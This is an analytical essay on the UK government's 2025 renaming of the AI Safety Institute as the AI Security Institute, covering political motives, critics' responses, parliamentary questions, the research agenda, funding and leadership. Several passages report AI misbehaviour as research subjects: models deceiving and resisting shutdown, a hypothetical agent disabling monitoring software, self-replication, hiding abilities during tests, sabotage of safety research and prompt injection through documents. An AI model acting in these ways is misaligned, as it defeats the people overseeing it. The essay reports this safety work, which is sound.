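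The AI bill offers mixed evidence on whether the government was trying to align with Trump. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported that when the bill slipped, Onwurah warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump camp, though she was also drawing an inference. But on the weekend before the Paris summit, Kyle told The Times, in an interview quoted by Transformer, that he still intended to make pre-release testing compulsory and was confident that Trump would not oppose it. He was therefore considering Trump's reaction, but did not think it ruled out a law that American companies might dislike.

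Kyle's warning in Munich about loss of control is harder to reconcile with a wish to please Vance, who had recently written on Twitter that the risks of AI were "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". Hogarth likewise said, in a comment that Transformer printed, that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". But the press release, which was probably the text most people in Washington would hear about, left these warnings out. A government that wanted to reassure the Americans without giving up this work might have divided its message this way. There is no direct evidence that anyone planned it, though, and a press officer's preference for simple examples would have had the same result.

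### Making safety sound compatible with growth

The government wrote more about growth than about any other motive. The title of its press release refers to tackling security risks "to unleash growth". Officials wrote that a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, and that "security and innovation go hand in hand". On this view, the institute's tests would identify dangers, companies would fix them, and firms and public services would then adopt AI with more confidence.

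This is an argument for having the institute, but it would have worked just as well under the old name, because a business that wants trustworthy AI presumably wants safe AI. For growth to explain the renaming, ministers must have thought that "safety" had come to suggest delay and regulation in a way that "security" had not. Vance's speech shows that some powerful people did associate the word with these things, and BusinessCloud reported that he had called for pro-growth policies to take priority over safety. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the change similarly and linked it to an economy in which even 0.1% growth was cause for celebration. But Kyle never said that the old word was bad for growth, so this step in the argument is also an inference.

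The talk of growth is weaker evidence of why the institute was renamed than its quantity suggests. The press release also announced the agreement with Anthropic, which was about economic opportunities, and some of the talk of growth refers to that. Starmer's government was also describing much of its AI policy in terms of growth at the time. The Action Plan helps explain the timing, because after January an institute named for safety fitted awkwardly into a programme to make Britain an AI superpower. Changing the name was also an easy remedy, as it required no cut to the institute's testing.

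### Keeping out of arguments over speech and discrimination

Kyle's denials in Munich about free speech and bias point to another possible motive. He ruled out roles that the institute had never had, which ministers rarely do unless they think someone suspects otherwise.

They had reason to expect such suspicion from American conservatives. In the summer of 2024 Elon Musk, who soon campaigned for Trump, had attacked the British government for its crackdown on rioters and their online supporters. Kyle did not escalate the quarrel, telling PoliticsHome that he was in "awe" of Musk's achievements. Meyer noted that the Trump administration opposed diversity and inclusion programmes, and that many observers had expected it to reject the Paris text for its references to inclusive AI. In his own speech in Munich, on the same day as Kyle's, Vance accused Britain and other European countries of retreating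 from free speech. The press release came out before Vance spoke, so Kyle's wording cannot have been a reply to him, but his complaint was already familiar.

The newsletter Transformer made this argument most fully. In 2023, it said, governments had been under heavy pressure to include bias and ethics in "AI safety", which had since made it harder to act on catastrophic risks because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part they disliked. Calling the work "security" might save the rest of the package. Transformer considered bias important but without political prospects for the time being. It also argued that the problem predated Trump's return, but gave the US election as the main reason for the change.

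This explanation fits the wording of the announcement and the edits to the website better than the others do, but it explains the new name less well. The government could have excluded bias and speech from the institute's work without renaming it, or renamed it and kept both. No official said that the aim was to protect the institute from political attack, though Kyle came closest when he remarked that its staff were not politicians. If the aim was to avoid an argument, the press release was clumsy, because it drew attention to bias and started one in the first news reports. British ministers may have accepted this if the people they most wanted to satisfy were in Washington, in which case this motive was much the same as the wish to reassure the Trump administration.

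### The renamings that followed

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the US did. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was about to rename the American institute. The draft name kept the word "safety", and an early press release gave the body largely the same duties as before. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

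Kyle therefore had no American name to copy. As late as May, some US officials were apparently willing to keep the word "safety", which Britain had dropped in February, so a British "AI Safety Institute" might have irritated the administration less than ministers may have feared. But the final American name did not include "safety", so if Kyle was trying to anticipate the administration's preference, he guessed correctly.

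The international network of institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too. In November 2024 Kyle had told MPs that Britain was a founding member of the "AI Safety Institute international network", which was meeting for the first time that day in San Francisco, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). About a year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* presented the renaming as part of a trend.

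Two other bodies, the American institute and the international network, also dropped "safety" from their names within a year. This suggests that the word had become a political liability, at least for anyone who had to work with the Trump administration, because a poor description of the British institute's work would not explain the other two changes. Those two changes are not fully independent evidence, since the American one may have made the network's unavoidable. The Americans replaced the word with "standards" and "innovation", and the network chose "measurement" and "science". Only Britain chose "security", and Kyle's own explanation is strongest for that choice, because the word does describe most of what the institute was already doing.

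## How researchers, charities and industry responded

Most public responses to the renaming appeared on 14 February 2025 or in the next few days. Critics had mainly the press release to work from, and few seem to have taken into account Kyle's warning in Munich about loss of control.

The critics also wanted different things. The Ada Lovelace Institute defended work on bias, while an American advocacy group thought the merit of that work was debatable and worried about accidents. A think tank that favours faster adoption of AI thought the institute was misguided under either name. Nearly all the known statements came from organisations, and comments by individual AI safety researchers for or against a narrower mandate are hard to find.

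### The objection about bias

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the fullest case against the change. Say's article *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* printed a long version of his statement. Birtwistle called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" and accepted that every government must deal with threats to national security. He objected that ministers had cut "any attention to bias in AI applications" from the institute's scope. They had earlier promised to tackle such harms through the institute, and he could not tell whether they still had a plan to do so elsewhere. He also wanted the government to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment.

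As evidence, Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report's findings on bias, discrimination and privacy, which the report treats as well-established harms. Kyle used the same report in Munich to support his warning about loss of control.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that he also made a practical argument, pointing to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK and warning that inaction could turn public opinion against AI. Kyle had justified the institute partly by saying that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. If that is right, a discrimination scandal could hold back adoption as much as a cyber-attack, so the government's own argument for growth is also a reason to study bias.

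A DSIT spokesperson replied to the critics that "Bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute", according to the technology news site UKTN. The spokesperson added that the announcement merely made this explicit, and that the government would continue to tackle bias by supporting "market innovation and regulators". Kyle gave Parliament a similar answer ten days later.

The spokesperson was broadly right about the institute's work, but did not mention Sunak's promise that it would explore bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the exclusion of bias "a significant departure from its original mandate". This is fair if the mandate means what ministers promised in 2023.

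Birtwistle's evidence can also support the government's side. If the harms of bias are already well established, regulators may be better placed to deal with them than a research body the government founded to look for surprises. But new models can be biased in ways nobody has yet measured, as the institute's own test of career advice showed.

Both sides claimed public support. Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". SC UK's *More Than a Name* quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the new mandate put the institute "precisely where the British public expects it to be". Neither cited a survey in these statements, and they may have been answering different questions. People could want the government to prevent discrimination by AI without having a view on which public body should do it.

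### Transparency and training data

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, told UKTN that the announcement was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development" that would weaken Britain's voice in the global debate. He said it was "simply incorrect" to treat bias and transparency as less than central to safe AI.

Dudfield's main concern was companies' training data, which affects what a model presents as normal or true and which companies rarely disclose in full. He argued that if the government turned away from the subject, it would leave "those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms" when they should be open to democratic debate. He considered security and transparency "mutually reinforcing", because the public needs both to have confidence in AI.

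DSIT's reply to UKTN addressed bias and free speech but not training data or transparency, which the institute had never been able to do much about. It could not make companies disclose their data, and it set no ethical standards that ministers could lower. Dudfield was therefore objecting more to the government's general direction than to the loss of any particular project.

Kyle's remark in Munich about sharing test results with allies but not with the public would have given Dudfield a stronger example, but his published comments do not mention it.

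### Accidents and loss of control

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made the clearest argument that "security" is narrower than "safety". The group's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. For example, aviation safety deals with aircraft that fail by themselves, while airport security deals with attacks. From the examples in the press release, the group concluded that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

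An AI system can also do harm that nobody intends. The group wrote that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and it expected people to delegate more and more decisions to them. A malfunction in a system that helped run an electricity grid, water supply or financial market could be devastating. The group compared studying only misuse to checking who was flying an aeroplane without checking the aeroplane.

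The group did not defend the work on bias. It thought "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan subject in the United States. It told American policymakers that they could copy the new name if they liked, as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and the technical failings of AI systems.

Kyle answered part of this objection when he warned about loss of control, both in Munich and in his written statement to Parliament, "AI Security Institute". The group's objection therefore held for the press release but not for the institute's remit.

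Kyle's remarks do not clearly cover accidents caused by unreliable models. His warning concerned systems that act without people directing them. But a model in a water treatment plant, for example, might misread a sensor without anyone misusing it or the operators losing control. The founding paper's definition of safety included such accidental harm. As with bias, the institute's work was narrower than what was promised in 2023. It had mostly published tests of models' capabilities and safeguards, and had not tested their reliability in particular industries.

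Brad Carson, president of the American non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less concerned about the change of wording. MacKenzie quoted him in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". Carson argued that a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe, and that neglecting national security makes it less safe. His organisation released the statement before Kyle spoke, so he was reacting to the name and to Vance's remarks in Paris more than to the details of the new remit. He took no position on the exclusion of bias.

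### Doubts about the security work itself

Khlaaf was one of the few named researchers to comment, and she doubted that the institute would be strict enough on security. Besides worrying about industry partnerships, she pointed out in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025) that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. An army that used such a model for intelligence work could therefore expose its secrets.

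She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" of flaws that "cannot be easily fixed or patched". If the institute cleared a flawed model for military use after such scrutiny, it would make the country less secure.

The government does not seem to have replied to Khlaaf. Kyle's texts describe work with Dstl on what a malicious person could do with a model in science. Khlaaf was asking whether the models are secure enough for the armed forces to rely on, which is closer to the meaning of "AI security" in the 2023 founding paper. The institute tested safeguards against attack, but that is only part of what she wanted it to examine.

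### Support for a narrower mandate

A DSIT spokesperson defended the change, telling UKTN and SC UK that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear" and that it would identify and mitigate the most serious risks. A research body with a few dozen specialists has reason to narrow its focus, and ministers had argued from the beginning that the institute should do what others could not. The newsletter Transformer argued that work on catastrophic risks would survive more easily politically if governments separated it from work on bias.

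The argument that dropping bias would help the institute concentrate on other work is weak, because it seems to have had almost no work on bias to give up. This doesn't weaken the political argument, because even a promise to study bias that the institute wasn't acting on could attract hostility in Washington.

Companies that sell security products were among the few to welcome the change openly. Suzanne Button, a technology executive at the software company Elastic, told SC UK she was reassured to see the government taking AI security more seriously. She approved of the focus on "tangible, immediate risks", but added that safety and security must work together and that the effect would depend on practical safeguards and clear regulation. Joseph Carson of Delinea, which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems, was less enthusiastic, valuing the institute's research but arguing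 that organisations had to strengthen their own defences and demand secure products from their suppliers. ADS, the trade association for aerospace, defence and security companies, reposted the government's announcement almost word for word as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the renaming. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti agreed with DSIT that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, but argued that a new name therefore "achieves little". She thought it also drew attention to the institute's limited relevance while China, France and the United States were concentrating on adopting AI. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that collected and spread best practice in using the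 technology. That would be a different organisation, and she did not explain who would then test models for the dangers she listed.

Bhatti and Button also understood the announcement differently. Bhatti thought the institute would no longer be committed to reducing disinformation. Button gave the use of AI to spread misinformation and manipulate public debate as a reason to welcome a body devoted to security. The press release supports either reading, because officials excluded "freedom of speech" without defining it.

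Outside Britain, Thian reported similar confusion in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page objected that safety covers transparency, bias, data security and responsible use, which "security" does not suggest. Thian wondered what would happen to the international network of safety institutes and to an AI safety agreement Britain had signed with Singapore three months earlier.

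### Questions in Parliament

The Commons science committee published Kyle's letter on 12 March, according to UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). MPs and peers asked what the institute could make companies do, but there is no known parliamentary question about the name itself.

On 25 March, nearly six weeks after Kyle had dropped the old name, an MP asked about giving regulatory powers to the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". Feryal Clark (2025), the junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems. In July another question asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied, in an answer titled *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of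 use. In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. Its lack of such powers had been a weakness since 2023, and the renaming did not change that.

On 7 July, an MP asked how the institute differed from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. This was the question closest to the dispute over the remit. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, described the institute as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing ways to reduce them, which would also have described it in 2023, before the renaming.

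Lord Vallance, the science minister, still used the word "safety" after the renaming. In a Lords debate on 21 July, he agreed that safety in AI was very important and continued, "That is why we formed the AI Security Institute" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In September he took a narrower view, telling peers that the institute looked at the potential risks of new models, but that there were "much broader questions" beyond what happens inside government (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He mentioned the Turing Institute's work on some of them.

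The strongest criticism from outside Parliament in the later months came from Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham. She argued on Opinio Juris in November that Britain and the United States were erasing the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety, along with principles of fairness and accountability adopted by the OECD and UNESCO. She warned that if governments study only risks they can already demonstrate, other risks will remain speculative because nobody has researched them. She quoted the director of South Korea's institute, who had said "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". She also said that members of the international network had rejected a British and American proposal to rename it, but they did later change its name.

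Rachovitsa's claim that the British institute "now" focused only on security risks was overstated. She also thought its research agenda left little room for work on human influence, meaning how AI affects what people believe and do. The institute was still publishing under that heading in April 2026, when it described a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

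### Three cases

The objection about bias assumes that the institute would otherwise have examined biased systems. Whether it would have done so depends on the system.

Birtwistle had in mind harms such as a government department's fraud-scoring software wrongly flagging benefit claimants from some ethnic groups more often than others. The Dutch scandal he mentioned was presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority's risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Such software is usually a fairly simple statistical model built for one purpose, whereas the institute tested frontier AI. Nothing in the institute's published work before February 2025 suggests that it would have examined a benefits system, and it would not have done so afterwards either.

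Responsibility for such a system had always rested outside the institute. In *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to existing equality and data protection law and to the regulators who enforce it. DSIT said in written evidence, which Baroness Chakrabarti quoted at a parliamentary hearing, that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

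The answer changes if the department builds its scoring system on a large language model. Before the renaming, the institute could have tested the underlying model by submitting pairs of claims that differed only in the claimant's ethnicity, much as its staff had varied the sex of the teenagers in their career test. Afterwards, such a test would have gone against a public instruction from the minister. An official running a benefits office is accountable for the result but cannot easily inspect an American company's model, whereas the institute often has access before release.

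A similar case soon arose in practice, when DSIT chose Anthropic to help build its GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers. The institute's test of career advice would have suited that assistant well. Birtwistle's objection is strongest here, although he mostly feared losing work that the institute might have done in future.

Ministers widened the institute's remit on fraud. Before February 2025, its tests of safeguards would have covered part of the problem of a chatbot that helps a fraudster write messages in a bank's name, although fraud was not on its original list. After the renaming, this problem clearly fell within the criminal misuse team's work. Critics who described the institute as narrower rarely acknowledged this change, though Birtwistle did.

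The last case is an agent that acts against its instructions. For example, a company might tell an agent to tidy its files, and the agent might disable the monitoring software to finish faster. The institute would have studied this before the change. Loss of control was one of the four areas in the founding paper, and AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists the possibility that models "might resist human control" among the concerns staff wanted to measure.

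In this case the Center for AI Policy's fear did not come true, because the institute would have studied the agent after the renaming too. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering a peer's question about binding functions for the AI Security Institute, listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. In April 2026 the institute published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and on why they sometimes act against their users' intentions. *Reflections on AISI*, by its departing chief scientist, who had joined before the renaming, describes research on keeping control of AI systems. When that research began, no developer had defences in place, so staff simulated some and attacked them. He did not mention the change of name.

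## The research programme after the new name

People who commented on the renaming in February 2025 had to rely on what ministers said about the institute. Its staff gave a much fuller account in *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda describes what each research team was studying, how it worked and what it hoped to do next. It gives no budget or headcount for any team, so it is better evidence of which subjects the institute covered than of how much effort it put into each.

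Staff divided the risks into six areas:

- cyber misuse, the use of AI to attack computer systems;
- dual-use science, scientific ability that can also help someone to do harm;
- criminal misuse, the use of AI in a range of other crimes;
- autonomous systems, which covers loss of control;
- societal resilience, the risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy and institutions;
- human influence, the power of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

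Other teams looked for remedies, working on safeguards and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The institute also researched control, meaning ways to oversee and restrain systems that may not be aligned. Two more teams tried to make the tests more reliable. One of them worked on drawing out a model's best performance, because testers who don't see it will underestimate the danger.

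The table compares these areas with what the institute had published or announced before February 2025.

| Area in May 2025 | Closest earlier work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 105 hacking exercises in the tests of May 2024 | Continued and grew |
| Dual-use science | More than 600 chemistry and biology questions | Continued under another name |
| Criminal misuse | A topic for the societal impacts team from autumn 2024 | New as an area |
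| Autonomous systems | Agent tests of May 2024 | Continued and grew |
| Societal resilience | Grants for research on systemic risks | Mostly new |
| Human influence | Survey on humanlike chatbots, work on manipulation | Renamed, formerly part of societal impacts |
| Safeguards | Attacks on models' refusals | Continued and grew |
| Alignment and control | Safety cases | New as separate areas |
| None | Two tests for bias, published in February 2024 | Gone |

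### Cyber-attacks, science and safeguards

By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, the hardest of which required roughly the skills of a human expert. Staff had found that such tests often understate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. They therefore had teams of cyber and AI specialists probe models at length, and measured how little human help an agent needed to finish a task.

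Next they planned to simulate company networks and industrial control systems. They also wanted to compare less skilled people who had an AI model with similar people who had only the internet. This comparison measures the model's uplift, or how much more a person can do with it than with ordinary tools. Ilott and Leung had described studies of this kind in November 2024, so the plan extended an existing method.

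Dual-use science appears to be a new name for the work on chemistry and biology. Staff wrote of "chemical-biological risks" in the agenda's introduction and of dual-use science in its list of areas. The agenda contains no further details of this work.

The safeguards team had moved on from the fairly simple attacks of 2024. It had tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for blocking harmful requests, and published AgentHarm, a set of tasks that tests whether AI agents refuse to do harmful things. AgentHarm found that leading models were "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests even without attempts to bypass their refusals. The institute then made AgentHarm part of its pre-deployment testing.

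The same team studied attacks on AI systems by third parties. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will later read, and so make the agent act against its user. This work is relevant to Khlaaf's concern that frontier models are themselves vulnerable, though staff did not discuss military use.

### More research on loss of control

Loss of control took up more space in the research agenda than any other risk, though the February press release had left it out. The AI Security Institute warned that models "may increasingly be able to autonomously cause catastrophic harms". Its autonomous systems team used methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to trace how a series of faults could lead to such harms.

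By May 2024, the institute's agent tests had mainly shown how long a task a model could finish alone. A year later, staff had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. They also planned to study whether models hide their abilities during tests, and whether they are inclined, as well as able, to resist control. These tests address loss of control much more directly than the earlier ones.

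The alignment team's first goal was to keep AI systems honest as they pass human-level ability and approach superintelligence. The team started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other faults, and because people could use an honest system to help with the rest of the research.

The team began by sketching a safety case. They wrote down the claims that would have to be true for a system to count as honest and looked for those that nobody could yet support. One way to support a claim is with what staff called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the claim is true of the system if a process such as training has converged, or settled on a stable result. The proof does not show that training will converge in practice, so the team needed separate evidence for that.

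One technique they hoped to improve was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too complex to check directly. A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it.

None of this research requires a human attacker, contrary to what the Center for AI Policy had feared.

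Alignment was new as a separate area in the agenda, but it grew out of earlier work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, recalled that the institute set up a safety case team shortly after he arrived in April 2024 and later split it into several teams. He did not date the split or connect it with the renaming.

### The end of "societal impacts"

The agenda has no area called societal impacts. The human influence area took over the earlier societal impacts research on manipulation and on people's relationships with chatbots, while the societal resilience area covers wider effects such as overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. Staff called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", though the institute had already offered grants for research on systemic risks, and its website had mentioned "societal resilience research" in February.

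The agenda does not include bias, discrimination or privacy as research areas, although ministers had listed all three for evaluation in 2023. None of the projects that staff described in it tests for bias. This absence of bias research began well before the renaming.

Criminal misuse, until then a topic for the societal impacts team, was the clearest addition and had its own chapter.

### How staff chose their priorities

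In May 2025, staff used criteria similar to those of autumn 2024. They considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models made it much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation was best placed to deliver the solution.

The main difference is that the agenda treats a threat to national security as a reason in itself to study a risk. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute had mentioned national security as an example of government expertise.

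The criteria still left room for other subjects. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon clearly meets them. The agenda also includes the danger that many interacting AI agents could destabilise markets, which involves no enemy but could cause widespread harm. Bias in a model that millions of people use might qualify on the same ground, so the criteria alone do not explain why it was missing. Kyle's instruction in February and the institute's lack of interest in the subject since early 2024 explain it better.

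Staff wrote that they had "evolved and sharpened" the programme as AI and its risks changed, and in response to "government and international priorities". At the end of the year, the interim director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", reflected in its new name. He had joined only a few months earlier and was not recalling the decision himself, but his account conflicts with Kyle's promise that the work would not change and with DSIT's claim that the announcement only made existing priorities explicit.

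The public agenda is also incomplete. Staff said their work was too sensitive for them to publish the full scope of their methods and objectives, and they withheld the whole chapter on dual-use science. techUK quoted Leung as speaking of sharing the institute's thinking "where possible". If the unpublished part is large, national security takes up more of the institute's effort than the agenda suggests.

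Staff hoped to have an effect by briefing governments and national security partners, turning their findings into international standards, and helping developers fix their models. They did not list informing the public as a main route, though it had been part of the institute's job in 2023.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's grants also show its priorities. The first fund under the new name, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million. The UK government said the fund would focus on areas critical to national security, such as misuse, although techUK noted that it also supported research into human oversight of AI.

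The Alignment Project followed on 30 July and was much larger. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had more than £15 million to support outside research on keeping AI systems following human goals and open to human oversight as they become more capable. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were to fund start-ups working on the problem.

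The other backers at the launch included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The advisory board included Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research.

Irving warned in the announcement that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Kyle said alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". Loss of control had indeed been in the remit from the start.

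By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. AISI put the additional money at £12 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute also joined. The first grants went to 60 projects across eight countries.

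In February the government said that £27 million was available through the fund and that a second round would open in the summer. The Alignment Project later said on its website that it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round, so it is unclear how much of the original money remained for the second.

Research on loss of control grew after the renaming. The Alignment Project opened with three times the funding of the Challenge Fund and had more than five times as much by the following February. Companies and charities supplied part of this money, so the total is larger than the government's own commitment, and the state's share appears in neither government announcement. The total also does not show how much time the institute's own staff spent on the subject.

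The project also made the institute more dependent on the companies whose models it tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic were now helping to fund a programme it led. There is no evidence that this affected any test result, but Khlaaf thought safety evaluation should be insulated from this kind of industry partnership.

### What the institute chose to highlight in December

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 to summarise two years of testing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* highlighted four findings, which covered cyber security, software engineering, biology and chemistry, and the pace of change, also measured using cyber tasks. It gave prominence to safeguards too, but covered autonomy only briefly near the end, stressing that early signs of it had appeared only in controlled experiments.

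The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists similar subjects and adds human influence. It also presents the Alignment Project as part of the government's response to a "potential loss of control".

These are largely the subjects of the institute's first full results in May 2024. Neither the press release nor the factsheet mentions criminal misuse. The criminal misuse team was less than a year old, and a report on two years of trends would naturally draw more on older test suites. Even so, the government was still presenting the institute to the public mainly through work begun under its old name.

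In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas on its website, and criminal misuse was not one of them. This does not show that it had stopped working on crime, because the list also left out dual-use science, which the institute was almost certainly still studying.

### Money and staff

In June 2025 the government set departments' budgets for the next few years in its Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million of the £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26, followed by £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and the £240 million covers only those last four years.

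The two figures are easy to confuse. In September 2026, a Bloomberg column in Mint described £240 million as money the institute got in 2025 and £66 million as its annual budget. In June 2026, the institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million "per financial year", although the published plan for that year was £60 million. DSIT had described its figures as a guide, so the institute may have received more than planned, but no published budget shows this.

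Under the official plan, the institute's funding would fall by 9% after the first year and then stay level, so inflation would gradually reduce its value. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was for planned activity "to maintain current operations". The renaming therefore brought no long-term increase in funding, although the institute had taken on criminal misuse and societal resilience. The government later announced an extra £120 million for the institute in its autumn 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

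Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Its testing also grew, from 16 models in its first year to more than 30 in total by the end of 2025, as Beaumont reported. These official figures come from the institute itself, which did not say how many people worked in each area. Some of the growth must also have come before the renaming, so the figures don't show whether the new name shifted staff towards crime or national security.

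### A director from GCHQ

The change of leadership looked more like a turn towards national security. Ilott, the founding director, had come from the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*, and his responsibilities still included the institute. Adam Beaumont succeeded him as the institute's interim director in the autumn. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* describes him as a former senior national security leader and chief AI officer at GCHQ.

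Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment, which the institute confirmed only after the newsletter asked. The article said the appointment appeared to "cement AISI's focus on national security" and would probably strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) called it a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

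Transformer's reading is the safer one. The institute had ties to GCHQ before the renaming, and Beaumont strengthened them. But there is little sign that this moved the institute's research away from safety. In his review of 2025, Beaumont listed among its achievements a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, methods for detecting models that hide their abilities, and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. He also welcomed a new partnership with Google DeepMind that covered alignment and the effects of AI on the economy. Staff had started much of this work before he arrived, so the review shows more about what he was willing to promote than about what he would have chosen himself.

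Most of the people around him had joined before the renaming. In June 2026, Hogarth was still chair and Summerfield still research director. Leung remained chief technology officer, although from August 2025 she divided her time between the institute and Downing Street (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). Irving was about to leave for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. He wrote that by then he was spending about 80% of his time advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

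Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that his successor was Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute.

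## The criminal misuse team and its findings

The criminal misuse team's main published study, from February 2026, found that the language models of 2024 and 2025 gave criminals little practical help with fraud. The institute has also contributed to legislation and guidance on child sexual abuse, the other crime ministers had named, but does not appear to have published any test results on it.

### The team and its leaders

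Christopher Summerfield led the team in June 2025, according to a job notice that one of its researchers posted to a mailing list for women in machine learning (Mai, 2025, *Research Scientist / Engineer opportunity in UK AISI's Criminal Misuse team*). Summerfield had run the societal impacts team since February 2024, and that team had taken up criminal misuse in the autumn. The new team was therefore probably an existing project that now had its own name, was working with the Home Office and was hiring.

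Mai listed the team's subjects as fraud, social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or information) and radicalisation. Ministers had not mentioned radicalisation when they announced the team. Mai did not mention child sexual abuse. In its research agenda a month earlier, the AI Security Institute had also listed that subject separately from criminal misuse, as an "emerging area" that staff were exploring.

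In early July the institute advertised for a "Criminal Misuse Workstream Lead", and for a scientist and an engineer to test AI agents and multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. The technology news site UKTN covered the recruitment in *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. The institute doesn't seem to have announced whom it chose as lead.

It has not disclosed the team's size either. In June 2025, Mai estimated that the whole institute had about 70 technical staff. Eight of the institute's staff, including Mai and Summerfield, co-wrote the fraud study, but its author list is a poor guide to the team's size because it can include specialists from other teams and leave out team members who were working on something else.

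The study shows that the work was still going on in early 2026, but there is little public evidence of what the team did later. The list of research areas on the AI Security Institute's website in June 2026 does not settle the matter, because it was incomplete.

### How the team divides its work

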